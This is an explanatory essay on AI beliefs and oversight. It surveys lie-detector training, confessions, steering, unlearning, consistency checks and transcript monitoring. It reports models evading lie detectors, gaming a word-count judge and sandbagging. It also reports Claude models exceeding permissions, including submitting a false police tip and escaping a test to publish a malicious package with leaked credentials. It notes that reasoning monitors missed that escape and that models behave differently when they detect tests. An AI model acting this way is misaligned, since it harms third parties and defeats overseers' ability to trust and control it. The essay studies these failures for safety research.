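*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Under one plan, the vault stops a thief. Under another, the thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The videos look the same, so people can't tell the plans apart by watching them.

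Christiano and colleagues argue that the prediction model must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. They therefore consider training a "reporter" that uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can only supply reliable answers for situations they understand, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

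Two kinds of reporter could do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" describes in human terms what the prediction model represents as happening. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They agree in the easy cases, but when the thief has tampered with the camera, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Human errors would even favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training videos, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 990.

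The belief about the diamond only has to last for one prediction, but the reporter must learn from easy cases how to read it in hard ones. If it doesn't, the overseers get a reassuring answer they can't check. The belief might also not exist, because a prediction model could learn that certain actions are followed by a picture of a diamond without representing a theft.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines a real case of unreported knowledge. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly anyway. The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects and used an uncensored model to collect over 1,500 facts that the answers should include. Over ten attempts per question, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed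 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. That training contained none of the facts, so the model must already have known them.

No method removed all the false answers. One of the most effective had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" gives another. The second answer may be the model's prediction of what an unbiased AI would write, which need not match what the model treats as true. Casademunt and colleagues could check the answers against known facts, but the owners of the vault could not. The study is therefore good evidence that unreported knowledge exists, but weaker evidence that people could read it when they don't already know the answer.

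*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to overcome the limits of human judges by telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it for what an ideal evaluator would accept. This could still produce a model that simulates a better-informed person.

### Training for honesty

Honesty training aims to make a model say what it believes. Trainers can't observe the belief directly, so they reward something that usually accompanies honesty, such as a true answer or a low score on a lie detector.

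Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences the rewards. They created 65,000 examples in which a user asks about background information that the model has. In one, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual happened. One prepared answer admits the incident and the other denies it. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples, then simulated reviewers who value an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

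If the probe caught a fixed share t of lies regardless of their wording, the average value of a lie would be

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

so honesty would pay whenever the probe caught more than a third of lies. However, a model trained with a probe that caught 57% of lies ended up lying in 93% of its answers. A lie with average odds of detection would have been worth only 0.29, but the model had learned wordings that the probe missed. With a probe that caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of its answers.

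Both models learned through GRPO, an algorithm in which the model tries several answers to each question and repeats what scored well. Another algorithm, DPO, trains the model on pairs of prepared answers, which gives it less opportunity to discover what escapes detection. DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% with realistic probes. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model also helped reduce lying.

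This kind of training only requires the model to keep track of information within one conversation, because Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts the text before it. They applied the probe to the original model's activations, so their results don't show whether a probe could have detected the trained model's lies from its own activations. Training for honesty about general knowledge also requires the model to hold the same belief in training and in later use. If it doesn't, the rewards may teach the model to contradict what it believes.

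It is also unclear whether training on true answers teaches honesty. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, had Qwen 2.5 32B judge whether a man or a woman wrote each of 400 blog posts, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained copies of it on either its correct or its incorrect answers and tested them on the 90 censored questions. Both kinds of training reduced the official Chinese framing by about 14 percentage points, so the effect seems to have come from further training in general rather than from the truth of the answers.

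The model may have believed its wrong answers, so Africa and Pfau selected 34 persuasive wrong answers to posts for which a probe identified the writer's gender 74% of the time. Training on these answers made the censored answers somewhat more dishonest but didn't affect results on the MASK lying test. But the probe had learned from the writers' real genders, so it may have picked up clues that the model never combined into a belief. If a model doesn't register that an answer contradicts its beliefs, training it on that answer can't teach it much about honesty or dishonesty.

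### Asking a model to report on itself

A confession is a second reply in which a model reports whether its first reply followed the instructions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers describe rewarding the confession only for honesty. Confessing doesn't change the reward for the first reply, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

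Confession methods allow for a judge that can sometimes be fooled. If a false confession succeeds half the time, an honest one still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Pointing out a known fault is also usually easier than inventing a convincing defence.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths for a judge that counted words badly. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge caught fewer of the model's failures as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

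This method assumes little about the model's beliefs, because the model confesses immediately after its first reply, while that reply and its stored activations are still available. It can report what it wrote even if it never noticed the error while writing. Motives are harder to check. On a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, confessions seemed to get worse with training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a score that would prevent its release.

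To report a motive, a model needs access to whatever caused its behaviour, and it may lack that access. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star on a wrong answer. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it from the content of the question without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the explanation is invented but not a lie.

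Hopkins and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Larger models often did better without training, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99. Models also judged a transcript more accurately when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked about themselves. A model can therefore score well by reading the conversation carefully, as any outside judge could.

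A better test of self-knowledge is whether a model knows something about itself that another model can't learn from its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

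Researchers have also tried to make models report aims they have learned. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes training models to confess simple mistakes so that they will also confess hidden objectives, but acknowledges that this works only if the model can put its objective into words. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one set of additional weights on many models with known habits, then tests whether adding those weights to other models makes them describe their own habits.

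Training a model to report on itself can change the behaviour the overseer wants to measure. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied models that researchers had trained to obey hidden instructions in a user's prompt. Training these models to report on themselves often stopped them from following the instructions. A retrained model might then truthfully deny following hidden instructions, even though the original model still followed them.

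### Steering along a truth direction

Steering requires a belief to drive behaviour along the direction that the overseer has found. A direction that reads truth well doesn't necessarily meet this demand. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They started from the mean difference Δμ, which is the average activations for true answers minus the average for false ones, and adjusted it to get

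w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Σ describes how much the activations vary among answers of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. The larger λ is, the less that variation matters, and when λ is very large the formula reduces to the mean difference.

Suppose two unrelated activations each differ by 1 on average between true and false answers, but the first has a variance of 4 within each group and the second a variance of 0.25. With λ = 0, the probe's weights are 1/4 and 4, so it relies almost entirely on the less noisy activation. If later layers mainly use the noisier one, steering with these weights will have little effect.

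The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. Sadeghi and Becker then steered the models along the probes' directions and along the mean difference, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The probes' directions shifted the models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

In another test with 4,000 factual questions, steering the models towards "unknown" made them decline more of the questions they had previously got wrong. The increase was 18–44 percentage points where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2–5 points where they had nearly always repeated the same wrong answer. Steering corrected 3–11% of the errors where at least one of five further attempts had been right, while a random push corrected 6–9%. So steering can make a model withhold an uncertain answer, but it did little about confident errors, which an overseer has more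 reason to worry about.

Steering worked better in other studies. *REAL* (2025) raised the rated truthfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers from 54.6% to 77.6% by choosing more carefully where in the model to steer. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction changed Qwen2 7B's results by 9.1 percentage points, while steering along a random direction had no significant effect.

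*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that steering Qwen3 4B to resist a user's challenge also made it less likely to correct its own mistakes. We would expect this if the steering direction controlled the model's willingness to change an answer rather than its belief in the answer. Steering also requires the direction to keep its meaning, but in the conversation about chakras, steering that had made "yes" more likely began to make "no" more likely.

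### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it no longer knows something, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Stability makes this harder, because a model that can use a fact under any wording may be able to retrieve it in many ways. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) points out that methods often train on only one form of a fact, such as a sentence giving the year of Stephen King's birth. The model can then still answer a question that takes another form.

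A model may also keep the knowledge but stop expressing it, as the censored Qwen models did. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that methods which only suppress a model's outputs can look successful on standard tests. So researchers attack the model after unlearning, for instance by training it further, to see whether the knowledge returns. An overseer who skips this step could release a model whose dangerous knowledge is easy to recover.

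In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that current unlearning methods fail because they target representations that are too general. An edit meant to remove one fact about a virus might mostly change how the model represents biology, and later training could easily undo that change. Their method finds the patterns that many facts share and excludes them before calculating the change to the weights.

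They tested it on dangerous facts about biology and hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. After an attack, the model's accuracy on these facts had fallen over 30 times as much as with the best existing method, and general performance had suffered a thirtieth of the damage. These ratios are impressive but don't show how much knowledge remained. If the older method lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, a drop 30 times as large would be 15 points.

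Even routine changes to a model can undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods fail when developers compress the weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead describes a method that moves dangerous knowledge into separate parts of a model that developers can delete. Anthropic has a related method that confines such knowledge to some of the weights so developers can easily remove it after training. In both methods, the developer puts the knowledge in one place, so they don't rely on it already being there.

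### Correcting a belief by retraining

Retraining requires more stability than any of the other methods because the correction should hold in every chat and survive later training. If a medical model believes an outdated limit for a drug's daily dose, a correction that works only when someone asks for the limit directly could leave the old figure in the model's treatment plans.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can implant plausible facts that a model then uses across many tasks. Correcting a false belief should often be easier than implanting a false claim, as researchers usually do, because the model's related knowledge will tend to support the truth. Misconceptions that are common in the training text may be an exception. Slocum and colleagues found that invented chats implanted a claim as well as documents did, but only if the model was trained to predict both the user's and the assistant's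 messages, rather than only the assistant's, as is usual.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used SDF to implant five sets of false claims, including one about the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The training left traces that researchers could read by comparing the models' activations before and after it. Measures to reduce the traces also affected how strongly the models believed the claims. An auditor could use such traces to discover what a developer has changed.

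Developers could also plant false beliefs as a safety measure, for example by teaching a model a weapon recipe that doesn't work. The model might still know enough chemistry to notice the error. If it believed the recipe, a lie detector would correctly classify its false statements about the recipe as honest, so the overseer would need a record of every planted falsehood.

Correcting a harmful attitude is harder than correcting a fact. Jose and Stastny's documents changed what a model said about reward hacking, but not what the model learned from reward hacking.

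### How much stability each method needs

Few of these methods need all of a model's beliefs to be lasting. A confession about word counts only requires the model's assessment to hold for one conversation. A correction to a drug dose has to last much longer, but it concerns one small group of facts, so a model with unstable political views could still retain it. The last column of the table rates the evidence that models meet each method's most important requirements.

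| Method | Exists | Stable | Readable | Drives behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Yes | For one prediction | Yes, even if the model doesn't report it | Yes, it shapes the prediction | Good that hidden facts exist; little on reading what people can't check |
| Honesty training | Yes | In training and later use, or within one chat for facts given there | If a lie detector sets the rewards | Yes, it must affect what the model says | Mixed; models can learn to evade a weak detector |
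| Confessions and self-reports | Yes | From the action to the report | Yes, by the model itself | Yes, if the report concerns motives | Good for visible faults, weak for motives |
| Steering | Yes | Wherever the overseer steers | Yes, to find the direction | Yes, along that direction | Mixed; weak for confident errors |
| Removing knowledge | Yes, before removal | No; stability makes removal harder | To check that it has gone | Yes, or it would do no harm | Good that knowledge is often only hidden; limited for lasting removal |
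| Correcting by retraining | Yes, after training | In all chats and after later training | To check the result | Yes | Good for plausible facts, weak for attitudes |

Someone who wants to use one of these methods can therefore limit stability tests to the beliefs and situations where the method depends on stability. For the drug dose, that means asking the model for treatment plans in many separate chats, and asking again after every later round of training.

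## What oversight can do without stable beliefs

Suppose a hospital finds that its model has no stable belief about a drug's maximum dose. The hospital can still compare every treatment plan the model writes with the current dosing guide. This catches an overdose whether the model was mistaken, copied an old document or lied. Similarly, a developer can run a model's code and an editor can look up its citations.

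These checks need somebody who knows the right answer or can find it, and they have to continue for as long as the model is in use, because a correct plan today is weak evidence that tomorrow's will be correct. They also don't reveal why an error happened. If the model had the wrong figure for a dose, the hospital could correct it, but that wouldn't help if the model had the right figure and gave another.

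### Reviewing what a model did

An overseer can judge actions in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

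In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Claude may have been playing a witness, or it may only have completed the form the way people usually do. Anthropic didn't need to know which to conclude that the tip was false and that Claude should not have sent it. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This term describes a pattern of behavior and implies nothing about Claude's beliefs.

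This kind of review can come late. Claude sent the tip on July 18, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip.

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had finished. If reviewers read 5% of transcripts, they have a 95% chance of missing an incident that appears in only one. Reading every transcript is expensive. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet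 access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. An earlier, much narrower search had missed a break-in from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents harm that a later review could only identify afterward, but the classifier has to classify each action before its consequences are known.

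A reviewer also needs to know what the model was allowed to do. In the security exercises, the prompts didn't specify which systems Claude could attack, and they stated that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a setup error. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording applies whatever the model believes. The old wording restrains a model only as long as the model believes it, and a model that finds a working connection has a reason to stop believing it.

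### Answers that cannot all be right

Some answers are impossible to check when an overseer needs them. Nobody can look up who will win an election in 2035. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed searching for sets of answers that cannot all be right. Their rules have the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Each x is a question, and f(x) is the model's answer to it. P is a relation between the questions, and a person can verify whether it holds. Q is a relation that must hold between the right answers whenever P holds.

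For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, so at least one is wrong. One must be wrong by at least five percentage points, because the smallest correction moves both to 45%. Finding this error takes no knowledge of football, and it doesn't matter whether the model believes either figure.

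The method works on systems that outperform every human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, on 200,000 positions that they rotated and mirrored in ways that can't affect who wins. The program's evaluations of the original and transformed positions, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Overseers of stronger models may need such searches because errors will be rarer.

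A model's answers can pass a consistency check and still be wrong, and a failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong. Failures are most useful for deciding which answers to examine more closely, since *Latent Coherence* found that persistent incoherence was a sign of factual error.

A more recent check tests whether a model's beliefs satisfy the martingale property as it reasons, meaning that its expected next belief equals its present one. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% but expects to put it at 70% after thinking for another minute, she already has a reason to say 70%. She can still expect to change her mind if her possible new estimates average 60%, as they would with equal chances of moving to 80% and to 40%.

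He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had one model reason about a question while another rated how strongly each step favoured a given answer. They then fitted the line

Δb = β₁ × b + β₀,

where b is the rating before a step and Δb is the change that follows. The slope β₁ should be zero. If it is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will on average end up four points higher, relative to its starting point, than one that starts at 40%. In other words, the model tends to talk itself further into whatever it already favoured.

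When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions from a Reddit forum. Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive slopes, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope down.

Forecasts tended to be less accurate when slopes were steeper, so the score may be a useful warning when nobody knows the answer. But He and colleagues found no such link when models predicted which papers a conference would accept. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are also well behind current ones.

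### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an overseer can read it for warning signs. If a model writes that it will make the tests pass by exiting before they run, a reviewer has good reason to inspect the code, even if the model has no stable beliefs. In its investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions more than its tools for reading activations.

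The most serious of those break-ins also shows how reasoning can mislead. Claude Mythos 5 was in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a simulated network. The model reached the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described the internet in its reasoning as a simulation.

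In July, Anthropic accepted this reasoning as a true account of what Claude believed and attributed the attack to a mistake about what was real. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It had shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh instances of the same model, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original reasoning, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real.

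Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed this incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, which also misled people. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it. A sensible precaution is therefore to have one monitor judge the model's actions without seeing its justification for them.

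Models also don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, and training can make them leave out more. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasons. An overseer who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning therefore can't assume that nothing is wrong.

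### Measuring again where it matters

Even if a belief lasts only as long as a conversation, an overseer can measure it during that conversation by questioning a copy of the model. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the 250th action, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went online. It jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript to save space.

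A measurement from any one of those moments would have been a poor guide to the others. The wording mattered too. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note its operators wouldn't read.

Anthropic therefore also changed the evidence in the transcript and let the model continue. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. So even an accurate, up-to-date reading of the model's stated belief would not have predicted whether it would act outside the exercise.

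Other changes did affect its actions. When the transcript included an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when placed last in the context, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier. Developers can therefore repeat the limits immediately before risky steps, without first determining what the model believes.

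This method is laborious because each test needs many runs and another model to simulate the outside systems' responses. The copy also contains the harmful actions the original had already taken, which may make further ones more likely. The results apply only to the situation tested, so a new task needs new tests, just as a truth probe needs examples from each kind of conversation.

### Training for steadier answers

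Developers can instead try to make models less sensitive to irrelevant context. In consistency training, they record a model's answer to a plain question, add something irrelevant to the question, such as a note about the user's phone battery, and train the model to give the same answer. The training target is the model's own answer, so nobody has to know the correct one. Fluri and colleagues point out that machine learning has long used similar methods where correct labels are expensive.

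This training makes wrong answers steadier too, a drawback that Xu and colleagues warned about with similar training. Developers also have to decide which changes are irrelevant, such as a phone battery, and which usually matter, such as an expert's objection. Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation was already too steady, since the model kept making it despite a great deal of evidence against it.

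Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious disagreements between its answers to paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The experiment changed only the instructions given to a 2023 model, so it is only weak evidence about training. Still, developers would be wise to keep some consistency checks out of training and use them to test the result.

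Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to satisfy the martingale property. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers provide no new information about the question, so its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. If θₙ is the model's set of probabilities after n answers, the requirement is

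E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n answers] = θₙ

for every number k of further answers.

Suppose a model first gives option A a probability of 60%. If it answers A, the probability of A next time rises to 90%, and if it answers B, the probability falls to 30%. The expected next probability is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, so the model's belief drifts upwards by six points on average. Kim and colleagues found such drift mainly in roughly the first five answers, after which the average probabilities settled.

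They then trained the model to start where it would otherwise end up. For two points in the sequence, k₁ and a later k₂, the training minimises

H(p(k₂), p(k₁)),

where p(k) is the model's average prediction k answers ahead and H is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The later prediction serves as a fixed target. In the example, this would push the initial 60% towards 66%.

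The training greatly reduced drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, including on two sets of questions outside the training data, and left Llama's accuracy about the same. Some of the original drift may have come from the unusual request for a list of answers. On one set of questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when its answer came from a list. Giving Llama a few answers it had produced separately removed most of that gap.

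The method did not always make the probabilities more trustworthy. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary questioning with questioning the trained model, which also saw one of its earlier answers. The average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percentage points on one set of questions but rose from 13 to 19 on another. Kim and colleagues warn that the method makes beliefs more stable whether or not they are true.

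The martingale property is also weaker than stability. If answering B in the example instead lowered the probability of A to 15%, the expected next probability would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%, and the model would pass. Yet a single random choice could move one chat to 90% and another to 15%. An overseer who needs the same belief in every chat would have to test for that separately.

### When the model recognises the test

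The main objection to relying on behaviour is that a capable model may behave well because it has detected a test. Upstox, citing an Anthropic document, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was generally more compliant when it detected signs of a test. Anthropic called this effect moderate and did not think the effect had masked important problems, because the company had also used interpretability tools and observed the model in pilot deployments.

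A model's view of its situation can also make it behave worse in a test than it would in reality. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. On the real internet, they might have stopped, or they might have explained away the evidence that it was real, as Mythos 5 did.

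Consistency checks have a similar weakness. Fluri and colleagues suggest that these checks could help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to give consistent answers when they are true. But a sufficiently capable model could keep a false story consistent, especially if it knew which answers the tester would compare.

The objection is a good reason to keep working on lie detection, which was meant to cover this case. But existing detectors don't cover it yet, partly because prompts seem to change a model's beliefs about its situation so easily. Even with full access to Mythos 5, Anthropic found only weak interpretability evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

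A model's behaviour can still give an overseer enough reason to act. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute could not determine when the model understood that its actions were real, but considered the behaviour alone serious enough to warrant attention.

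Testers can also measure whether signs of a test affect a model's behaviour. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 of 100 runs when the task looks artificial and in 12 of 100 when it looks real. The difference is a warning even if nobody can read the model's belief. Making the realistic version convincing is difficult, and Anthropic describes building tests that represent ordinary use as an open research problem.

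Even if a model recognises tests, developers can look for evidence that some kinds of misconduct leave in real use. Anthropic gives the examples of altered records, hidden code changes and mislabelled transcripts. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has little real use to examine. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, neither its test behaviour nor today's lie detectors can show how it will behave after release.
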